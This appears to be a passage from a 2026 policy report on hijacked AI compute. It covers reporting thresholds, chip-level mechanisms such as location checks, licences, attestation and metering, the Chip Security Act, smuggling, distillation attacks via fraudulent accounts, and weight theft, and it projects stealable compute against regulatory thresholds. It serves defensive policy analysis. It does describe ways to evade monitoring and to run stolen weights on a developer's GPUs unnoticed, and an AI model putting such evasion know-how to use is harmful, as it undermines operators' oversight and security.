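SB 53 comes closer, because it lets members of the public as well as developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. But the law defines those incidents in terms of frontier models. The hospital's case wouldn't qualify, since the original model took much less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

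An AI regulator could use reports of stolen compute to link incidents that look minor on their own. If twenty owners each reported an unknown training job using the same software, the regulator might recognise a single training run spread across their machines. It could then warn owners of similar systems and look for the resulting model. A police investigation would usually be too slow for this.

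The reporting threshold would need to be based on computing power, not just money or lost data. Suppose, for example, that owners had to report any theft above 10^21 FLOP, which is about 700 H100-hours, or three and a half days on the hospital's server. The ShadowRay cluster could have passed that threshold within a day at its estimated maximum speed. The hospital's four-hour incident would fall below it. A threshold low enough to include that incident would also cover many trivial cases.

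Most reports of stolen compute would probably concern cryptojacking. Victims often delete the intruder's software before anyone works out what it did, and some would rather not admit they were careless. A regulator that punished every owner who reported a theft would soon receive fewer reports. It would probably do better to exempt owners who report promptly and honestly from fines, unless they had ignored earlier warnings.

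Governments could begin by adding a few questions to the forms that victims already complete. The forms could ask how many GPUs the intruder used, for how long and, if the victim knows, for what kind of work. The cybersecurity authority could then pass unusual cases to an AI regulator, which in the EU would naturally be the Commission's AI Office. The United States has no federal AI regulator with a comparable role, so Congress or the Commerce Department would first have to decide who should receive the reports.

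## Could chips detect that they have been hijacked?

Most proposed ways to police AI chips wouldn't detect a hijacking. They check where a chip is, whether its licence is valid or whether someone has altered its firmware (the low-level software that controls it), and an intruder usually changes none of these. A count of the work each chip did would be more useful, because the owner could compare it with the jobs that were supposed to run.

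Functions like these are called hardware-enabled mechanisms when they are built into the chip or its firmware. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a scale from deployable now to speculative. Most of the deployable ones only monitor chips or rely on administrative action, such as closing an account. The ones that would enforce limits inside the chip still need years of research.

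### What the mechanisms check

Location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance = round-trip time × 300 km per millisecond ÷ 2

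If a chip's reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. Networks are slower than light, so the chip is probably much closer, and several landmark servers can narrow the area further. If a chip registered in Singapore were really in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 25 milliseconds.

Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software already uses communication delays and server data to judge whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

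A time-limited licence is a digital certificate that a chip needs to keep working normally. The chip checks the issuer's signature, and a new certificate has to arrive before the old one expires. In a scheme that Ansari takes from the research organisation RAND, a GPU without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. In another, by Petrie, thousands of tiny circuits each hold an allowance of computation that runs down as the chip works. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Intel sells a product that unlocks processor features in a similar way, but licences of this kind for AI chips are still only proposed.

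Connection limits would give each chip fast links to a fixed group of approved neighbours and slow links to everything else. One proposal caps connections outside the group at 1 gigabyte per second. The limits are meant to stop people from combining many separately acquired chips into a large training cluster. No AI chip has such a limit, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative.

Remote attestation, in which a chip provides a signed statement of its state and software, already works. An Nvidia GPU measures its firmware and configuration and signs the results with a key Nvidia installed during manufacture. An Nvidia service compares the results with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. Nvidia runs these checks daily or on demand for customers of its fleet software who have Blackwell or Vera Rubin chips, the generations after the H100. The H100 also has attestation features, but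 the fleet software doesn't support them.

Metering counts the operations a chip performs. H100s already have counters for operations, memory traffic and power, but Nvidia designed these to find faults, and they offer little protection against tampering. A secure version is still at the research stage and might need a separate processor, in a sealed enclosure, to monitor everything that goes in and out of the AI chip.

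Workload classification, discussed earlier, uses similar measurements to infer what kind of job is running. It already works in clouds where customers cooperate.

The table applies each mechanism to the hospital example from the discussion of compute laws, in which an intruder breaks into a server with eight H100s and fine-tunes a model in under four hours.

| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 | Likely result during the hospital break-in |
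|---|---|---|
| Location verification | In use as software | Correct location |
| Time-limited licence | Proposed | Valid licence |
| Connection limit | Proposed | Approved neighbours only |
| Remote attestation | In use on recent chips | Pass, unless the intruder altered the firmware |
| Metering | Basic counters exist, secure version proposed | A higher count than the hospital's own jobs explain |
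| Workload classification | Works in cooperative clouds | A training job, which may or may not look unusual |

### Why a hijacked chip looks normal

Mechanisms aimed at smuggling are designed to detect a chip that has moved, changed hands or joined the wrong cluster. In a hijacking, the chip stays where it was and only the person giving it instructions changes. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) similarly notes of Nvidia's software that a chip's location doesn't establish who is using its computing power. An intruder on another continent wouldn't lengthen the signal delay, because the reply still comes from the chip in the hospital.

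The same is true of stolen cloud logins and fraudulent accounts, because the chips stay in the provider's data centre.

These checks would not cover a botnet of home PCs. Nvidia's fleet software supports only data-centre chips, and the location rules before Congress leave out chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres.

Attestation could catch an intruder who altered the GPU's firmware, but most thieves don't need to alter it. The ShadowRay attackers, for example, used a system that accepted jobs from anyone.

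A licence with a computation allowance could also accidentally reveal a theft. Suppose the hospital uses its GPUs a quarter of the time, or 1,440 GPU-hours in a 30-day month, and buys an allowance of 1,600. An intruder using all eight GPUs would exhaust the spare 160 hours in 20 hours. The hospital would run short before the end of the month and have a reason to investigate, although its doctors might be waiting for scans by then. The example fine-tuning job takes only about 30 GPU-hours, so the spare hours would cover it and the hospital would not run short.

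Connection limits could hinder a fraudster who rented hundreds of servers under different names and tried to combine them. But a limit of 1 gigabyte per second wouldn't prevent this, because it is 40 times the minimum connection speed that Pluralis required for its internet training run. The fraudster could still use training methods that need little communication between servers.

The most practical exception is the out-of-hours alert suggested earlier for small owners. Nvidia's fleet software already shows customers how busy their GPUs are and lets them set their own alerts. Nvidia's example, however, is an alert for low utilisation, because idle GPUs waste money.

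### Checking the user as well as the chip

A licence could name an authorised customer or job as well as the chip. Before each job, the owner's scheduling system would issue a signed permit stating who requested it, which program would run and for how long. The chip would not run at full speed without the permit.

A signed permit would offer more protection than a password on the server. An intruder who gains full control of a server can usually override its software checks, but couldn't forge a permit if the signing key were on a separate, well-protected machine.

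The nearest proposal in Ansari's survey is multiparty control, in which a training run can't start until every required party has signed it. Nobody has built a prototype, and the designers still have to decide who should hold the keys and what happens if one party doesn't respond. The idea makes most sense for very large jobs, because few owners would accept the delay for every four-hour job. If two people had to sign, a thief who wanted 1,000 H100s for a month would have to deceive or impersonate both of them, while the requirement would be a small burden for the owner on a job that size.

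Permits help less when the thief has the owner's credentials, because a valid signature doesn't prove who used the key. In the Mandiant case described earlier, the intruder applied for extra GPUs from inside the victim's cloud account. If the provider had issued permits automatically, the intruder could probably have obtained one. A physical security key or a phone call to a second employee might have stopped the request, because a stolen login wouldn't have been enough.

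In cases of account fraud, the permit would be only as reliable as the provider's check on the customer. Charles Parks, who obtained $3.5 million of cloud computing by fraud, would have received genuine permits for as long as the providers believed him. Permits would also be awkward on home PCs, since few gamers would want to approve every program that uses their graphics card.

Signed usage records could expose a theft even if the thief had valid credentials, though they don't stop it. Each chip would count its operations, sign the total every hour and send it to a machine that people who log in to the server can't control. The owner would then compare the totals with a log of approved jobs. In the hospital's case, the chips would report about 30 GPU-hours of work on a night when the log listed no jobs.

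The comparison has to involve someone who knows which jobs are legitimate. If a thief uses a cloud customer's stolen login, the provider's job log will include the thief's jobs, so the totals will match. Only the customer can tell that its staff didn't request those jobs. In account fraud the customer is the thief, so the comparison finds nothing, and it can't be done at all for a household, which has no job log.

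Owners of busy clusters would also have trouble spotting small thefts. Suppose the records and the job log for a cluster of 1,000 H100s normally differ by up to 5%. A thief could stay within that margin while using 50 H100s, which matches the highest estimate of the ShadowRay 2.0 cluster's compute. More accurate logs would narrow the margin, but the owner would have to account for every test run and failed job.

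Detecting hijacking is easier than detecting smuggling in one respect, because the chip's owner wants detection to work. Ansari's analysis of attacks on chip hardware assumes that the adversary has the chip and may be able to open it, probe it or interfere with its power supply. A remote intruder usually can't do any of this. A hospital might therefore get useful protection from improved versions of the counters already on its chips, long before anyone perfects the sealed enclosure needed against a hostile government.

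### The costs for honest owners

Usage records can reveal business secrets, such as when a company began a large training run and how long it took. Cloud companies would have to protect these records from thieves and competitors, and sending them from Europe to the United States could raise questions under EU data protection law. NVIDIA says its monitoring program collects only machine data, can't change the server's settings and has public source code.

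Customers may also want to hide their work from the owner of the hardware, and confidential computing is partly designed for this. A cloud provider that offers confidential computing will see less of what its customers do, including those who lied about their identity. The versions Ansari describes couldn't yet handle jobs spread over several GPUs, so they were unsuitable for large training runs.

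Remote licences would give criminals a new target. Someone who stole the key used to sign licences might be able to forge them, and someone who disabled the licence service could slow or stop every chip that depended on it. Governments may object even if the system is secure, because whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's AI systems. Ansari considers this political problem harder than the technical one.

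Ordinary failures would be expensive too. If a network fault kept the hospital's licence from renewing and its GPUs dropped to 1% of their normal speed, a four-hour job would take almost 17 days. Losing one day on a cluster of 3,250 H100s would waste about $540,000 of computing at Azure's on-demand price. Designers could allow a grace period before the slowdown, but a thief could also use the chips at full speed during that period.

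A system that only raises an alarm avoids most of these dangers. If the alarm is false, an employee loses some time and the hospital's scans continue. The owner has to respond quickly, though, because a fine-tuning job can finish before anyone reads the alert.

### Nvidia's monitoring software

Nvidia's software, Fleet Intelligence, uses a small program that customers install on each server. The program sends data on power, temperature, errors and usage to an Nvidia service. When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, the company described it as optional and said that Nvidia GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The software became generally available in May 2026 and is free.

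Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that optional software might do little against smugglers, who could choose not to install it. Nvidia later announced, on 30 November 2026, that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use the software. They can use it to show American officials where their chips are during an audit, and Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery.

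*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. That is probably around 1% of the world's AI chips, based on Epoch AI's estimate for December 2025. Coverage should grow as the neoclouds comply, but TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia gave no timetable. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the company hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse.

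One reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that he supports safeguards against smuggling but fears that the new American export rules will delay customers who have already passed background checks. He would promise to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval.

The requirement wouldn't cover the hospital, because it isn't a cloud company. The hospital could still install the software voluntarily and watch for unexplained use. But the usage data comes from a program running on the server, so an intruder who controlled the server might be able to interfere with it. The signed integrity check is harder to fake, but it covers firmware and configuration rather than the jobs people run.

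### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring location checks or something similar for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Congressional leaders want to attach this chip-location bill to the annual defence package, and Eastland reports that the last lawmaker whose consent they needed gave it on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. The final text wasn't yet public, though the bill had reportedly changed little.

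The most detailed recent version is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), from Representative Bill Huizenga, who leads the effort in the House. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism". This could be a location check based on signal delay, but also an on-site audit or a trusted company's regular confirmation that all its chips are accounted for.

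The text doesn't direct the department to require kill switches, physical changes for location checks, or features that disable a chip outside an approved area. It also doesn't apply the new requirements to chips in the United States, so it wouldn't protect an American hospital.

A hospital abroad might not gain much either. The main requirement is to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a prohibited destination. The department may also require companies to report when they can't rule this out. A hijacked chip that has never left the hospital would pass this check, and the hospital would have nothing to report.

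Two passages could eventually lead to something more useful against hijacking. One calls for an initial study of ways to verify whether someone has "illegally diverted or accessed" a chip, and the other for a later study of ways to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation". Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* also says that the committee's version orders research into safeguards against misuse and theft. But a study would not require chips to have such safeguards, and lawmakers may have been thinking mainly of Chinese companies that gain access to smuggled chips.

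Under Huizenga's text, the later study is due within two years, and the department then has up to two more years to require better mechanisms. If the Act became law in December 2026 with those deadlines, the department might not impose new requirements until December 2030, and they would apply only to exports.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say that China has repeatedly obtained restricted chips through smuggling. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) argues that the bill would make export controls more effective. An earlier draft published by the US House of Representatives also suggests that better tracking could let the government approve larger shipments to more countries, which would benefit chipmakers.

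The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. This estimate doesn't include everything companies would spend to add and maintain the mechanisms.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's experts told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the experts put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. Foster's claim is more believable, at least for cooperative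 customers, because Nvidia decided to impose location software on overseas customers, but that doesn't show the software would work against a smuggler who tampered with it.

Other critics think the bill is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the committee's version allows periodic inspections instead of surprise ones, which would give a dishonest company time to hide the fact that chips are missing. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also wants the Commerce Department to act well before its deadlines. Surprise inspections would help find smuggled chips, but counting chips wouldn't reveal the hijacking at the hospital, because all eight GPUs would still be there.

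Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. How well this protected against theft would depend on whether the licence covered only the chip or also the person using it.

### Chips already in use

New mechanisms built into hardware would take years to reach most owners. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips with it to come into use. If work began in December 2026, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

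Older chips would stay in use for years. In May 2026, South Africa's Lengau supercomputer was still using V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. A hospital that bought H100s in 2024 and kept them for nine years would be using them until 2033. Thieves could look for machines without the new functions, much as the ShadowRay attackers looked for A100s.

Software can reach existing chips much sooner, but not all of them. Fleet Intelligence supports the H100's generation and the two that followed, which leaves out the A100.

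## Why steal compute when other illicit routes exist?

Anyone who wants to train a large model against the rules would usually do better to smuggle chips or rent them abroad than to hijack them. By the best public estimate, smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, compared with at most 50 in the hijacked ShadowRay 2.0 cluster. Hijacking appeals most to people with neither money nor a supplier. People who only want to use a capable model may not need to train one, because they can download a model, steal one, or copy much of what it can do by collecting its answers.

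### Smuggling chips

Smugglers usually order chips through a company in a country where the sale looks legitimate, then send them on to China. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion this way. The three are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, its general manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside "fixer" (Fortune, 2026). Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers and that a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*.

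Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips with the combined speed of 141,000 H100s. In a year they would deliver about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, three and a half times the outside estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

Prosecutors haven't proved that all of this hardware reached China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth there, all within about three weeks in April and May 2025. At the same price per unit of compute, that would equal nearly 29,000 H100s. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, while Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw's trial has moved to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Super Micro isn't a defendant.

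The indictment also shows how physical inspections can fail. It alleges that Sun helped set up "dummy" servers in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect the real ones, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The real servers had allegedly already gone to China. Dummy servers would be less likely to pass a location check that required each chip to sign a reply.

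The US cases of 2025 were much smaller. In December the Department of Justice announced Operation Gatekeeper, which targeted a network that had allegedly smuggled about $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A month earlier, federal authorities had arrested four men accused of shipping Nvidia chips from Alabama to China through Malaysia and Thailand (Fortune, 2025). But even a small smuggling case can involve a lot of compute compared with hijacking. One case on Epoch AI's list involved 400 A100s, equivalent to about 126 H100s, which is more than twice the highest estimate for the ShadowRay cluster.

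Some smuggling attempts fail. Within two weeks of the Super Micro charges, prosecutors announced another case, involving a company in Thailand. Nvidia said the would-be smugglers hadn't passed its checks and had received no GPUs from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

Epoch AI combined two methods to reach the total of 660,000. In the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists believe went missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and unnoticed smuggling. In the second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It gives a 90% chance that the true total is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

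Nearly nine tenths of the allegedly smuggled chips come from two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The evidence on Megaspeed is mainly that it imported about 50,000 more GPUs than Nvidia catalogued at its sites, which doesn't show where the others went. Epoch AI also had to guess what share of smuggling is discovered, and chose about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

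Earlier estimates are similar in size but aren't independent checks. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. These implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the data patchy. Epoch AI based its dealer method partly on CNAS's.

Trade records offer separate evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the Super Micro price, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, though some of these may be the same chips that appear in the indictments.

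The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which senators introduced in 2025, targets smuggling rather than hijacked computers. The bill would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines for export violations. These rewards could work well against a smuggling scheme that needs brokers, shippers and warehouse staff, since any of them could report it. They could be less effective against hijacking, since a hijacker may have no accomplices.

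### Renting abroad

A Chinese company can often rent chips abroad legally. Renting becomes illicit when the customer lies about who they are, or when an unlicensed data centre exceeds the November 2026 rule's limit of about 760 H100s.

The IAPS brief discussed earlier gives the best available figure for China's remote use, the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent commercially, so China's remote use would be only 7% of that supply.

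The rental and smuggling estimates are almost equal, but they imply different totals for China's compute. If 670,000 rented H100s raise China's total by 60%, as IAPS suggests, China has about 1.1 million without them. If 660,000 smuggled ones make up a third of its compute, as Epoch AI estimates, it has about 2 million in total. The sources may be counting different kinds of chip, but neither figure can be very precise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute without a KYC scheme or something similar.

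The choice between renting and smuggling may depend on price. Renting an H100 costs about $61,000 a year at Azure's on-demand rate, or $12,000 to $20,000 from specialised clouds that charge a third to a fifth as much. The alleged Super Micro purchases cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, and Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price, or $27,000 to $35,000. A company that wants to train one model is therefore likely to rent, while one that expects to keep its chips in use for years may prefer to own them, particularly if it fears that a cloud provider will cut it off.

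### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic and several other companies forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

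The allegations grew much larger in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot. DeepSeek accounted for another 12.1 million in 14 days of July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and kept the answers for training.

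At this scale, distillation overlaps with the LLMjacking trade. The accused companies allegedly reached Claude through proxy services that opened accounts with stolen or fake credit cards and used API keys stolen from customers. Claude's answers came from computers that Anthropic owns or rents, so if the allegations are true, the distillers obtained inference compute by fraud, although they wanted the answers rather than the compute itself.

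Anthropic says Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds, which wouldn't look strange for a busy software company. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another group. But the campaigns left enough evidence for Anthropic to name the companies, and in February it traced some of DeepSeek's alleged accounts to individual researchers.

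Training on the collected answers takes surprisingly little compute. Suppose each of the 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, and the student had 70 billion parameters. By the six-operations rule:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about 10 H100-years. If the exchanges averaged 17,000 tokens, like those of the proxy customers that Sysdig observed, the total would be about 86 H100-years, still only 0.2% of the estimate for Grok 4. At $16 per million tokens, the average price Sysdig used for Claude 2, a distiller who paid for the answers would spend between about $5 million and $41 million.

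Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because extracting capabilities at scale requires advanced chips. The calculation supports this only in part. Building a student model good enough to learn from the teacher's answers takes a great deal of compute, but training it on those answers does not. If the student is an open-weight model, someone else has already built it.

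The US government has made broader allegations. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their development strategy, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies got at least one date wrong. They wrote that DeepSeek copied several American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

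China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese developers (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed covered the story. Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

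There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic is accusing its competitors, and outsiders can't inspect most of its evidence. Caixin Global (2026) quotes a Chinese compliance professional who thinks American companies have lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft signed a letter in July urging policymakers to distinguish distillation from unauthorised data collection. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI industry. Counting exchanges doesn't measure how much worse the Chinese models would have been without them.

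Blocking accounts won't end distillation. Developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which makes the practice hard to stop entirely, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

### Stealing or downloading the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the trained model without having to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws. It also defines five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states.

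There doesn't seem to be a confirmed public case of an outsider stealing a frontier model's weights. In the best-known leak, someone posted Meta's first Llama model online in 2023 after Meta had offered it to approved researchers. The ShadowRay attackers had access to AI models on one victim's server, but those weren't known to be frontier models.

The size of a model's weights does little to protect them from theft. A thief could copy a model as large as Kimi K3, which takes up 1.4 terabytes, in about three hours over a 1-gigabit connection. Anthropic describes a criminal group that took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. A frontier developer can guard its weights far more closely than most companies guard their data, such as by limiting how fast anything leaves the network. But if a thief gets past these defenses, a few hours of copying could replace tens of thousands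 of H100-years of training.

Most people have no need to take that risk, because anyone can download an open-weight model that is only months behind the best closed ones. This is usually the obvious choice for a criminal group. But a state may want the best hacking model before its targets can fix their software, and those months could justify an expensive operation against a developer.

### The routes compared

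The table shows annual capacity for hardware and the largest known or alleged case for the other routes. The costs are rough, and those for hardware exclude electricity and staff.

| Route | Largest scale | Duration | Cost to the user | Chance of exposure | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked cluster | 35 to 50 H100-years a year (generous estimate, ShadowRay 2.0) | Days to months | Mostly the intruders' time | High under heavy use | Training capacity |
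| Smuggled chips | 660,000 H100-years a year (estimate) | Years | $27,000 to $35,000 per H100-equivalent | About one in four (Epoch AI's assumption), often after delivery | Training capacity |
| Overseas rental | 670,000 H100-years a year (estimate) | Length of the contract | $12,000 to $61,000 per H100-year | Low if legal, higher through a front company | Training capacity |
| Stolen weights | No confirmed frontier case | Permanent once copied | Unknown, probably high | Unknown | A finished model |
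| Distillation | 151 million exchanges in three months (alleged) | Months of collection, then permanent | $5 million to $41 million at ordinary prices | High at this scale | Some of the teacher's capability, with a good student model |
| Open-weight download | Models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters | Permanent | Free, plus hardware | Very low | A finished model, some months old |

The smuggling and rental figures cover a whole country's access, whereas the hijacking figure covers one cluster. The Super Micro case is a fairer comparison because it concerns a single alleged scheme. Even so, the chips involved could deliver 386 H100-years of compute in one day, more than the ShadowRay cluster could supply in seven years.

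### Does hijacking rank last because access is short?

Hijacking is not a viable way to train a frontier model. People often point out that the owner can expel the intruder at any time, but that is only part of the reason.

Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes 800 H100-years. If owners expelled the thief after 30 days on average, the thief would need to capture about 195 clusters of ShadowRay's size, at the top estimate of 50 H100s each. If no owner ever noticed, the thief could finish in a year with 16 clusters, but even 16 clusters that large, full of suitable GPUs, would be hard to find. A smuggler who can move thousands of chips in one shipment doesn't need to find and capture many separate clusters.

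Smuggled servers can also remain in use after the smuggling is discovered. The alleged Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, and the arrests came in March 2026. Prosecutors can jail the people involved, but they can't easily recover servers from China or switch them off. A hijacker loses access when the owner locks them out, even in the middle of a training run.

Theft ranks higher for small jobs, because the thief may finish before anyone reacts. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model takes an afternoon on eight H100s, while a smuggled server might take weeks to arrive. Running a model depends even less on uninterrupted access. Anthropic describes criminals who used one stolen API key to attack other organisations and broke into a French retail chain. They used the key for roughly three weeks, which would be very little time to train a large model.

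Most small jobs could also run on legally rented compute. Hijacking therefore ranks last among the options for large training runs and somewhere in the middle for small jobs, depending on whether the thief can pay rental fees.

### When hijacking is the better choice

A skilled intruder with no money and no supplier can't buy smuggled chips or rent a cluster. They can download an open-weight model but may have nothing to run it on. Hijacking is the only route in the table that provides hardware to someone who can't pay for it.

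Someone with stolen compute could also turn it into money and rent machines instead. Charles Parks mined nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency with $3.5 million worth of cloud computing. Spending those proceeds on renting GPUs would buy less than a third as much compute, but the GPUs could all be in one place, on a fast network, with no owner trying to remove the user. That might be better for a large training run. It wouldn't help someone whom every provider refuses to serve, so sanctions make using hijacked machines directly more attractive.

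A state may instead steal compute for deniability. If it runs a hacking model on hijacked machines in another country, investigators who trace the attack will first find an innocent owner. A spy may also want the model close to the victim's data, as in the Mandiant case. Both uses involve inference, for which a few GPUs may be enough.

Deniability is a weaker reason to train on hijacked machines. A state can train a model on smuggled chips in its own data centre, which foreign investigators can't enter. If it used hijacked clusters instead, any of the owners could notice and provide evidence.

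The most worrying exception is someone who steals both a model's weights and the compute to run them. Running a model as large as Kimi K3 takes at least 24 H100s. A month's use comes to only two H100-years, but few individuals own such hardware. The thief could instead hijack some of the thousands of chips owned by the developer whose weights they stole.

An intruder who ran the model there might never need to copy the weights out, so a limit on outgoing files wouldn't stop them. In a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, 24 would be 0.024%, far less than the 5% margin of error in the earlier example of usage records. Unlike someone with a stolen API key, the intruder could also avoid the monitoring that the developer applies to ordinary customers. Export controls and compute thresholds wouldn't apply, since the chips would still be with their lawful owner and the training would already be finished.

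No public case fits this description, and it would be very difficult to do. Frontier developers have better security staff than a hospital or university, and they have strong commercial reasons to know what each server is doing. An intruder who left the weights in place would lose access to the model as soon as the developer found them. To keep using it, they would have to copy the weights and find somewhere else to run them.

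## Will stealable compute catch up with what frontier training needs?

Stealable compute probably won't catch up as long as the compute used for frontier training keeps growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips. The legal thresholds are easier to reach, because they stay at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP while the number of chips a thief might find keeps rising. If the largest thefts grew as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, one of them could reach the EU threshold in about 2028.

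### Four factors

The compute that thieves could take depends on four things:

stealable compute = installed compute × share exposed × share of each machine usable × time before detection

Installed compute is the world's stock of AI chips, counted in H100-equivalents. The exposed share is the fraction of that stock an intruder could get into, and the usable share is the fraction of each machine's compute the intruder could take while its owner keeps using it. Multiplying these three by the time before detection, in years, gives the total stealable compute in H100-years.

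The growth rate is known only for installed compute. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the stock had passed 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* puts its growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth was slightly slower in 2025, when the stock tripled by Epoch AI's estimate.

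Frontier training runs have grown faster than that. Sastry and colleagues found that training compute doubles every six months, which is fourfold growth a year, and Epoch AI's review of internet training put the growth at about fivefold a year. If the other three factors stayed the same, the gap between what thieves could take and what a frontier run needs would become 2.6 to 8 times wider in five years.

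The table starts from the ShadowRay 2.0 cluster's 35 to 50 H100-years per year and assumes that the largest theft grows 3.3-fold a year from November 2025.

| Target | H100-years | Multiple of the ShadowRay cluster | Year a theft could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
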